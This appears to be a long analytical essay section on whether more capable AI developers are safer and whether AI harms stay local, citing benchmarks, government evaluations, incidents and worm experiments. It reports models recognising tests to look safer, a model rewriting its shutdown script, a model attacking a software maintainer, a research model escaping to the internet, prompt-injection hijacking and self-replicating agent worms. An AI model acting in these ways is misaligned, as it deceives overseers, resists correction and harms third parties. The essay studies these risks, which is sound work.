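Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether popular safety tests measured anything other than general ability. They took the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths, and reduced them to one capability score for each model:

$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

Here $B$ is a table of standardised results with a row for each model and a column for each test. $PC_1$ is the set of weights that best captures how the models differ. The resulting score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

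Ren and colleagues then compared each safety test's ranking of the models with their ranking by capability. A negative correlation means that the more capable models were less safe. Some of the results were:

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises what people consider wrong | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It doesn't repeat common misconceptions | 0.81 |
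| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike when making decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | It refuses harmful requests disguised with tricks that people wrote | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids unethical acts in text adventure games | −0.53 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | It lacks knowledge that would help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

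Scores on about half of the tests largely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its better scores as progress on safety, the practice the paper's title refers to.

On tests like ETHICS and TruthfulQA, the fourth premise is true but uninteresting. A weak model scores badly because it has less knowledge, and a model that can recognise a wrong act may still commit one. Behavioural tests are more relevant, and on those the more capable models did no better or did worse. With so few models, the jailbreak result is too weak to distinguish from chance. The biology result is almost true by definition, since a model with more knowledge of biology also has more knowledge of dangerous biology. But the sycophancy result is a real problem for the premise, because being more capable doesn't require a model to flatter its user.

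These were 2024 models, and developers have since put far more work into safeguards. The largest recent comparison, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tested models as agents. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models by hiding instructions in material that an agent would read during its work, such as an email or a web page. An attack normally counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

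Attackers hijacked all 13 models at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also a highly capable model. The correlation between capability and the attackers' success was −0.31, so the more capable models were slightly harder to hijack. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 30% of the time. Within Anthropic's Claude family, though, the more capable models resisted attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and the way its developer trained it mattered more than its capability.

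AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reached a similar conclusion from competition data. Capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attack. AISI thinks the effort a company puts into building and testing its defences matters most. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a general way around one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a system released six months later. Greater capability can also help an attacker, for example if the model understands an obscure language that the weaker program monitoring it does not.

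Safety tests may also overstate how safe capable models are. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went in a few months from almost never noticing they were being tested to noticing nearly as often as American ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use. More capable models are presumably better at recognising tests, which could explain some of the apparent link between capability and safety.

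### American and Chinese models

A comparison by the American government fits the premise much better. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises tests that CAISI, part of NIST, published in September 2025. The tests compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. The best American model did better on almost every test of ability, and solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

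DeepSeek's models also did much worse on security. Agents built on the most secure one were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safety training, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

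The announcement was also political. The US Commerce Secretary used it to declare that "American AI dominates" and to call relying on foreign AI dangerous. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the differences are too large for a biased choice of questions to explain. But comparing one Chinese company with two American ones can't establish a general rule about developers.

It also matters how weak DeepSeek was. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports on a later model that CAISI tested in April 2026. A developer eight months behind the leaders is less capable than they are, so the premise looks right in relative terms, but such a developer is still very capable. The public is protected only if careless developers are too weak to cause harm, and trailing the leaders by eight months doesn't make them that weak.

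One company can evidently be good at one part of safety and poor at another. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which tested a more recent Chinese model, found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, although it was less resistant than the closed American models to a program that kept inventing new attacks. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of 10 tasks that asked it to build working attacks on real software flaws without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

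Within weeks, the Chinese company Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models were directed to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so its greater capability did not come with more effective safeguards.

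Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI took this to mean that it could attack small, poorly defended businesses by itself once someone had given it a way in. Nobody defended the simulated network, which made the task easier than a real attack. Even so, a model well behind the leaders was able to carry out a serious attack, and its safeguards didn't prevent it.

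In the GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own computers from downloaded weights, but it tested the American models' safeguards with their companies' filters switched on. This makes the Chinese models look worse than differences in safety training alone would. Those filters can matter a lot. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Still, CAISI's method fairly measures what people get when they download a model.

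### How much care developers take

A model can fail tests even when its developer took a lot of care, or pass them by luck when the developer took little. The main attempt to grade care itself is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, protects whistleblowers and publishes a plan for handling serious risks. The table compares the scores with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). A score of 4 corresponds to an A and 0 to an F.

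| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F |

The three companies at the top also make the most capable models, which is the best evidence for the fourth premise. The likely reason is that a company that can pay for the largest training runs can also pay for a safety team and outside testers, and it attracts enough attention from governments and journalists to have a reason to do so.

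The Index probably exaggerates the differences between companies, because it depends on what they disclose. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, so a company that tests its models thoroughly but privately will score badly. Chinese companies in particular publish very little. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had published safety results for that specific model, and only nine had them by the day of release. The companies may have run tests they didn't publish, and the count includes no equivalent figure for American companies.

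Even the best grades are low. On preparing for threats to humanity's survival, Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a D+.

Tracking the same companies over time is less reassuring than comparing them with each other. If greater capability led to more care, their safety scores should have risen as their models improved. Between December and July the leading companies released much stronger models, but the top three scores hardly changed. (The number of indicators rose from 35 to 37, so small changes mean little.) Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

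DeepSeek has moved in the other direction, publishing its first policy on severe risks on 3 December 2026, too late for the Index to take into account. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that the company will sort new models into three levels in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model at the lowest level is weaker than the best open-weight model already available, one at the middle level matches or beats that model, and one at the top level matches the best closed models. An internal committee of at least seven people must approve releasing the weights of any model at the middle level or above. Whenever DeepSeek plans to release a model's weights, it will also test the model without the filters it uses on its own service.

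This looks like a developer becoming more careful as it becomes more capable, as someone who accepts the premise would hope, but it happened after DeepSeek had already released several powerful models. The levels also depend on what other companies have released. As rivals release stronger models, a model that would once have needed the committee's approval can be released without it, although it is no less dangerous in itself. Liu adds that nobody yet knows whether companies will keep to such policies when they cost them business.

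### Whether cutting corners is competitive

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the fourth premise in *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to their book, where they argue that "corner-cutting is often competitive". Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers knew about flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system and played them down, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies were, and still are, giants in difficult industries. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the behaviour in both cases to pressure to sell high-performance products sooner and more cheaply than competitors.

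Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests took engineering skill. Its software detected when a car was being tested and switched the full pollution controls on only then. The cheating was also hard for customers to notice, since drivers can tell if a car is slow or won't start but not how much nitrogen oxide it emits. Companies that sell AI face similar incentives, because customers soon leave a model that writes bad code but may never find out that a model is easy to hijack. Competition therefore puts much more pressure on developers to become capable than to become safe.

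The analogy has other weaknesses. Volkswagen and Boeing are famous because they were already huge, and nobody would think of a reckless carmaker that went bankrupt in its second year. The two cases prove that a company can be both reckless and able, but they aren't evidence of how common that is. Both companies had also built up their engineering over decades before these scandals, so the people who cut corners may have been relying on skills that a more careful generation had developed.

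Yudkowsky and Soares also say it isn't obvious that Volkswagen or Boeing is less competitive for having such a culture. That seems right for Volkswagen, which sold more vehicles than any other carmaker in 2016, the year after the scandal broke. But it is doubtful for Boeing, which has delivered fewer airliners than Airbus every year since 2019, when regulators grounded the 737 MAX. A company may gain from cutting corners for years and then lose more than it gained.

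Regulators made that loss much larger. They could ground every 737 MAX in the world, and Volkswagen paid tens of billions in fines and settlements. AI developers have much less to fear from getting caught, so if anything they are more tempted to cut corners than car or aircraft makers.

Their third example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Yudkowsky and Soares reproduce a July 2025 headline reporting that xAI had released a pornographic anime companion and won a contract with the US Department of Defense. According to the subheading, the most advanced version of the company's chatbot, Grok, was still identifying as Adolf Hitler. This example lacks the weakness of the other two, because xAI was founded only in 2023 and had no earlier generation of careful engineers to rely on. Within about two years it had one of the most capable models in the world. A year later, Future of Life Institute found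 no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team.

One company is enough to show that the fourth premise has exceptions. This exception matters because a careless developer with a leading model connected to a large social network can affect a great many people.

### When leading developers fail

Grok answers users in public on X, Musk's social network. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI later apologised and blamed a software change that was live for about 16 hours and made the bot echo extremist posts. The company released Grok 4, its new leading model, on 9 July.

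The damage was much worse in January 2026, when users of X used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of real women, and of some children, into sexualised pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Hobbyists had been making deepfake models for years, but people had to find and run them. xAI offered a similar ability to anyone on X who could type a request.

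The other two cases involve organisations that take safety seriously. In July 2026 AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When staff later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, it did not attack less often. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

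This resembles what the amateur's OpenClaw agent did to Scott Shambaugh five months earlier. In both cases, the people in charge gave an agent access to the open internet, and it put pressure on a stranger who maintained shared software. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, which is normal when testing what a model can do. The people involved were among the most skilled in the world at this work, and their model was far more capable than the amateur's. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replayed scenario, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much safer they are.

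OpenAI failed to contain a research model. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the model gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. It now trains them without live internet access and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Liu reports that Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January to allow more time for safeguards.

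The OpenAI case is evidence both for and against the premise. A company with some of the best engineers in the world failed to keep a model within the limits it had set. But it noticed, stopped work for 11 days and changed its methods, which must have been very expensive. Few hobbyists keep the records they would need to detect a similar failure.

Skilled developers are therefore better at finding and repairing their failures, and those who run models on their own servers can repair them for everyone at once. Whether their failures do less damage in total also depends on how many people use what they make. If a model fails with probability $f$ each time someone uses it, and people use it $n$ times, then

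$$\text{expected number of failures} = f\,n$$

In the hijacking competition, the worst model failed 17 times as often as the best. If the same ratio held in ordinary use, the safest model would produce as many failures as the least safe one once people used it 17 times as much. A popular chatbot has far more than 17 times the users of a typical amateur project. A leading company's chatbot could therefore cause more total harm than an amateur's, even though it fails less often and each of its users is safer.

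### What a correlation would and wouldn't do

Suppose that capability and safety do tend to go together. How much protection that gives depends on how strong the tendency is, and an invented example can show this. Give every developer a score for capability, $C$, and one for safety, $S$. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call a developer dangerous if its capability is more than one standard deviation above average and its safety is below average:

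$$P(\text{dangerous}) = P(C > 1 \text{ and } S < 0)$$

Both thresholds are made up. No one knows where the real ones are or whether real scores would follow a bell curve, so the percentages below do not estimate how many dangerous developers exist.

About 15.9% of developers are above the capability threshold. If the two scores are unrelated, half of those are below average on safety, which makes 7.9% of all developers dangerous. A positive correlation reduces that share:

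| Correlation between capability and safety | Dangerous developers, as a share of all | Dangerous developers, as a share of the capable ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.6% | 3.5% |

The premise therefore has real force if the correlation is strong. At 0.8, only about one capable developer in 29 is below average on safety. At 0.5, which most social scientists would consider a strong correlation, it is one in five. The hijacking competition suggests something weaker still. If its 0.31 between capability and resistance to attack were the true figure for developers, about 5% of them would be dangerous. (The 0.28 that Anthropic's researchers found among banned accounts is similar in size, but it relates skill to how worrying a person's behaviour was.)

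Yudkowsky and Soares would object to the safety threshold, since they think nobody can build a superintelligence safely with current methods. If they are right, every developer falls below the safety threshold for superintelligence, and the dangerous developers are the capable ones, who make up 15.9% of the total whatever the correlation between capability and safety.

Downloading a capable model also removes the protection. Suppose every developer starts from a downloaded model that is already above the capability threshold. All of them then meet the first condition for being dangerous, regardless of skill. The half who are below average on safety also meet the second, so 50% are dangerous whether the correlation between their own capability and safety skills is 0, 0.5 or 0.8. At a correlation of 0.5, dangerous developers are 16 times as common as they would be without the download.

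A downloaded model comes with some safety training, so 50% is too high for developers who leave that training alone. If it were worth one standard deviation of safety skill to each of them, 15.9% would fall below the safety threshold. That is still twice the share when everyone built their own models and the two skills were unrelated. If every developer removed the safety training, deliberately or by accident, the share would return to 50%.

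## Many developers and rare failures

The argument's fifth premise is that any remaining harm is small and local. This is usually true of a single project, since most amateur apps have few users and an agent that deletes its owner's emails hurts nobody else. But the public is exposed to all the projects at once, including the rare one whose damage spreads.

### How small chances add up

Suppose that each of $n$ developers independently has a probability $p$ of causing a serious incident. The probability that none of them causes one is $(1-p)^n$, so

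$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.001, each developer is very unlikely to do serious harm, but a large group of them is almost certain to include someone who does:

| Developers | Chance of at least one incident | Expected number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 5 |

Nobody knows $p$. By one count, owners had exposed about 500,000 OpenClaw agents to the internet by March 2026. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 39%. At one in a billion, it would be 0.05%. For leaks of customers' data, $p$ is clearly high, because such leaks happen all the time. For a catastrophe that kills millions, there are no past cases from which to estimate $p$, and a large $n$ alone is not enough to show that one is likely.

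Asya Bergal raised a version of this problem on an AI safety forum, asking what would happen if very many people could build an unsafe general AI before anyone could build a safe one. One commenter guessed that about 1% of those able to build it would do so, which would mean trouble once roughly 100 people or groups had the ability. Another had met two people who considered building such an AI an important goal, one of whom was "prepared to walk over bodies" to do it. The commenter admitted that two people are probably not a representative sample. A third thought it unlikely, though worth considering, that so many people would ever have the ability at once. This commenter thought that one of the first few to get it would probably go ahead, and that things would then quickly become much better or much worse.

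### Failures with a shared cause

The formula assumes that one developer's failure has nothing to do with another's. That is unrealistic when thousands of them build on the same few models. Suppose that there are still 5,000 developers and $p$ is still 0.001, but a hidden flaw in a base model makes everyone who uses it fail together:

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one incident | Incidents if one base model fails |
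|---|---|---|
| 5,000 independent developers | 99.3% | not applicable |
| Ten base models, 500 developers each | 1.0% | 500 |
| One base model for everyone | 0.1% | 5,000 |

The expected number of incidents is five in every row. Sharing a model makes an incident less likely, but the incidents happen together. Five leaks spread over a year are a nuisance, but 5,000 on the same day could overwhelm the people who fix them, and each leak would then do more damage.

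Real projects fall between these extremes. Chance alone can change how far fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, so two developers with the same model and data may not get the same fault. One commenter on Bergal's post expected copies of the same more advanced AI to act almost as a single agent, even without information about each other. Another replied that companies would fine-tune their copies for different customers, and that copies can be opponents, as when a program trains by playing against itself.

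### The unilateralist's curse

Some decisions need only one person to get them wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine $N$ people who can each take an action that affects everybody. All of them want to act only if the action would do more good than harm. Its true value is $V^*$, and each person's estimate is $V^*$ plus a random error. If $F(x)$ is the probability that an error is no larger than $x$, and the action is in fact harmful, the probability that somebody takes it is

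$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N$$

This is the earlier formula, with $p = 1 - F(-V^*)$ as the chance that one person misjudges the action. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, one person acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts wrongly is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

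Lack of skill would make the curse worse if it makes people's estimates less accurate. Doubling the standard deviation of the errors raises the chance to 31% for one person and 77% for four.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home". Many others could have brought in rabbits but chose not to, which made no difference once his were breeding. Publishing an uncensored model is similar, because strangers can copy it before its maker reconsiders. An app that leaks its own customers' data doesn't override anyone else's decision in this way.

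Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share what they know, accept a majority vote, or demand a better case before acting. In one version of the model, a person who shares the decision with three others should act only if they estimate the action's value to be at least one standard deviation above zero.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse isn't a flaw in collective action as such, because rational people would allow for it. That is true, and Bostrom and colleagues accept it, but people can correct for the curse only if they realise that others face the same choice and have some idea how many do. A hobbyist releasing a model probably hasn't thought about it.

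A more awkward objection is that much historical progress came from people who did what most of their contemporaries opposed, as did valuable leaks such as Daniel Ellsberg's release of the Pentagon Papers. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their principle, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues defend the principle by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse usefully offset it. Neither suggestion settles whether such action has done more good than harm overall. For AI, the objection is strongest where mistakes are easy to undo, so it is weaker for the release of model weights, which is not.

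### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The worst case for the fifth premise would be a technology that lets almost anyone cause mass destruction. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

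His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to build one, any science student could eventually have worked out how to destroy a city. A government could hardly have kept the method secret or banned glass.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone opposes, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something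 at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. The order of inventions matters, because a vaccine or a detector that comes early can make a later weapon much less dangerous. The urn metaphor leaves this out, so disaster looks inevitable for anyone who keeps drawing, though Bostrom does say that protective technology can end a period of vulnerability. His general remedy is far more policing and global governance, but a government able to watch everyone could abuse that power for a very long time. Narrower measures are easier to accept, such as his suggestion that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it.

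Unskilled developers have not used AI to harm anywhere near 15% of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people, so the hypothesis is no evidence that amateurs are a catastrophic danger today. It does give a reason not to assume that harm will stay small just because it has been small so far, since the physics of uranium, rather than anyone's restraint, kept amateurs from building nuclear bombs.

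### The Morris worm

Software provides a better-documented example of a local mistake spreading widely. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to measure the size of the internet. *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat* recounts that it infected roughly 10% of all connected computers within 24 hours, though that figure began as a rough guess. Systems crashed at Harvard, Stanford and NASA. The worm got in through flaws that administrators knew about but had not bothered to fix.

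The mistake was in how the worm handled machines it had already infected. It was supposed to check for an existing copy and, if it found one, usually leave the machine alone. Morris expected administrators to fake such a copy as a defence, so he had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often. A machine the worm reached 70 times would end up with about ten extra copies, all competing for its processor. When Morris tried to send instructions for removing the worm, the network was too clogged to deliver them.

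Morris was highly skilled and later became a professor at MIT. Few amateurs could have written his worm in 1988, so the case fits the old idea that incompetence protects the public. But it also shows that someone can cause a large accident with little malice.

Whether a self-copying program stays local depends on $R$, the average number of new machines that each infected machine infects. If $R$ is below 1, the expected total from one starting machine is

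$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - R}$$

which is 2 machines when $R$ is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. Above 1, the infection can keep growing until it runs out of vulnerable machines or somebody stops it. A programmer can't read $R$ off the code, because it depends on how other people have set up their computers. The safe way to measure it is in an isolated network, which a careless developer is unlikely to build.

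### Agents that copy themselves

Several teams have tested whether AI agents could spread like worms. Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai found that 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). The prompts more or less asked for this behaviour, so the result shows that these models can copy themselves, not that they would do so unprompted. But an unskilled owner could easily write such a prompt, perhaps as a joke.

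Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm around an open-weight model that runs on a single graphics processor. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so repairing a few flaws stops it. This one generated a different attack for each machine and used the machines it captured to run more copies of the model. It didn't rely on any company's service, so no AI company could have cut it off. In 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it spread to an average of 62% of them.

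Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, calculates that a full attack succeeded only about 37% of the time. The worm still reached most of the network because other copies tried again where one had failed. If two attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 60% of the time, and the same arithmetic applies to many developers.

The experiment was easier than a real outbreak because Guan and colleagues had planted common flaws on the machines, but harder because they didn't design the worm to hide. They are specialists, and they credit much of the worm's success to the software they built around the model. They have withheld the details of that software, so an amateur can't reproduce the worm just by downloading the same model. That would change if somebody published a working version, because using a worm takes much less skill than designing one.

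An agent may not need to copy its model to replicate. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that copy only their instructions and memory, which are small text files, and then run on whatever model they can reach. Model weights are much harder to move because the files are so large. In early 2026, such an agent would have needed a strong model for long tasks, and the companies hosting those models could have shut it out. Open-weight models have since become much better at long tasks, which weakens that protection.

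On 5 March 2026, Lemmer-Webber predicted in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* that a worm outbreak would come soon. She pointed to an attacker who had tampered with Cline, a coding tool, so that it installed OpenClaw with full access on about 4,000 users' machines. This was not a worm, because the installed agents did not go on to infect others. Seven months later, Anthropic still described the spread of small models to smart televisions and household appliances as something that might happen soon, according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026). Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI models are approaching the ability to replicate autonomously*, likewise calls fully independent replication unproven. The laboratory results make an outbreak plausible, but Lemmer-Webber's predicted date looks too early.

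A participant in the forum discussion *Adaptive agentic worms are here* guessed that a worm carrying a collection of known attacks could compromise at least half of American organisations, without AI having to invent new ones. If that is right, defences are alarmingly weak, and it is unclear why nobody has already released such a worm. Criminals may prefer attacks they can control and charge for, but that preference would do little to restrain a curious student developer.

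### Disasters that need little intelligence

The programmer Matthew Honnibal has a name for a catastrophe that comes from foolish, avoidable mistakes rather than from a superintelligence. He calls it the "clownpocalypse". As summarised in AI Minor News Flash's *Are AI Agents Leading Us to a 'Foolish Apocalypse'?* (2026), his essay warns of a tipping point at which AI can develop attacks so cheaply that they cost less than they earn. If an attack costs $c$, succeeds with probability $q$ and then earns $G$, a criminal profits on average when

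$$qG > c$$

A fall in $c$ makes poorer and smaller victims worth attacking, even if $q$ stays low.

One of his examples is a flaw in "skills", files of instructions that people download for their agents. An attacker can hide commands in a part of the file that the agent reads but that doesn't appear on the formatted page. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly demonstrated this with a skill called "What Would Elon Do", which he pushed to the top of a skills marketplace. The flaw remained unfixed for weeks. This is good evidence of carelessness, but it is far from an apocalypse, and the criminals who struggle to make money from break-ins show that $G$ can be small.

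Kendiukhov's *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (March 2026) adds that the ability an AI needs to cause a disaster depends on who is trying to stop it. Kendiukhov asks whether a moderately capable AI could do catastrophic harm to a civilisation that responds badly, whereas most stories of AI takeover involve a brilliant machine and a reasonably competent civilisation. For example, officials might order a laboratory to turn off its safety filters, companies might reject a safety technique because it adds 2% to costs, and people might openly help a dangerous AI because they find it exciting or profitable.

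Slow repairs can lower the skill needed to cause a global disruption, as they did in 2017. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix months earlier, yet NotPetya alone did more than $10 billion of damage. But Kendiukhov's scenarios involve AI that is slightly above human level in the relevant fields and could help make a new virus. They are less relevant to a hobbyist using today's models, except where Kendiukhov imagines a laboratory's secrets leaking to people with no safety culture.

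One commenter thought that incompetence might limit the disaster as well as cause it. AI development depends on chip factories, research laboratories and a working internet, so AI that filled the internet with scams and faulty code could stop further progress in AI before it killed everyone. Humanity would survive, but the harm would still be large and widespread.

### Defenders, arrests and warnings

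AI also helps the people who repair software. *Agents with agency* suggests that attackers and defenders stayed roughly balanced online because both were short of human attention. Agents relieve that shortage on both sides. Guan and colleagues propose adapting their worm to find and fix flaws, and Clark imagines defensive agents that patrol the internet like white blood cells. Guan's idea seems better, at least if the computers' owners agree to it. In 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm and installed Microsoft's fix, but its traffic clogged the networks it was supposed to protect.

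Defence also depends on speed. Guan and colleagues' worm used public warnings to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended. A company with automatic updates can fix such flaws before a worm reaches it. The amateurs who left their agents exposed probably won't, and their machines can then be used to attack others.

Arrests do less to limit this kind of harm. They stop a criminal from continuing and may deter others, but they can't stop a program that spreads on its own. A court convicted Morris in 1990, long after administrators had removed his worm. The threat of prison also doesn't deter people who don't expect to cause damage.

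A more hopeful reply is that small failures teach people to prevent large ones. The unilateralist's curse supports this. If many people or AI systems are considering something drastic, the first to try will probably be one that badly overestimates its chances, and its failure will alert everyone else. One participant in the discussion under Bergal's post doubted this for advanced AI, because a system clever enough to do serious damage would also be clever enough to wait. That objection doesn't apply to amateurs, who have no reason to hide their mistakes.

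People have a mixed record of learning from such warnings. Within weeks of the Morris worm, the American government funded a permanent emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. Yet WannaCry and NotPetya succeeded 29 years later for much the same reason as Morris: people had not installed fixes. People can also draw the wrong lesson from a feeble failure, as in 2023, when ChaosGPT's weak model made the idea of a destructive agent look ridiculous.

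### Whether a few capable developers matter more

Even if the total risk from AI is large, most of it may come from a small number of skilled organisations. Suppose that ten leading developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that 5,000 amateurs each have a 0.01% chance. Each group would cause 0.5 catastrophes on average, although any one amateur is 500 times less likely to cause one than a leading developer. Halving each amateur's risk, or doubling each leading developer's, would make the leading developers the larger source of risk.

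The record so far favours this reply. The American government blamed Russian military intelligence for the NotPetya cyberattack, and xAI's Grok made sexualised pictures on a scale that hobbyists had not approached. In 2026 OpenAI accidentally attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face and later explained the incident at a security conference, as Willison describes. These organisations had the ability and the reach to do a lot of damage.

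But other people sometimes get hold of tools that skilled people built. NotPetya and WannaCry both used an attack that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost control of. The makers of Mirai, software that takes over cameras and other household devices, published its code in 2016. Within weeks, a group that included a minor used a variant to try to disrupt Sony's PlayStation Network, a gaming service. The attack also hit Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, and for much of a day millions of people had trouble reaching Twitter, Netflix and PayPal.
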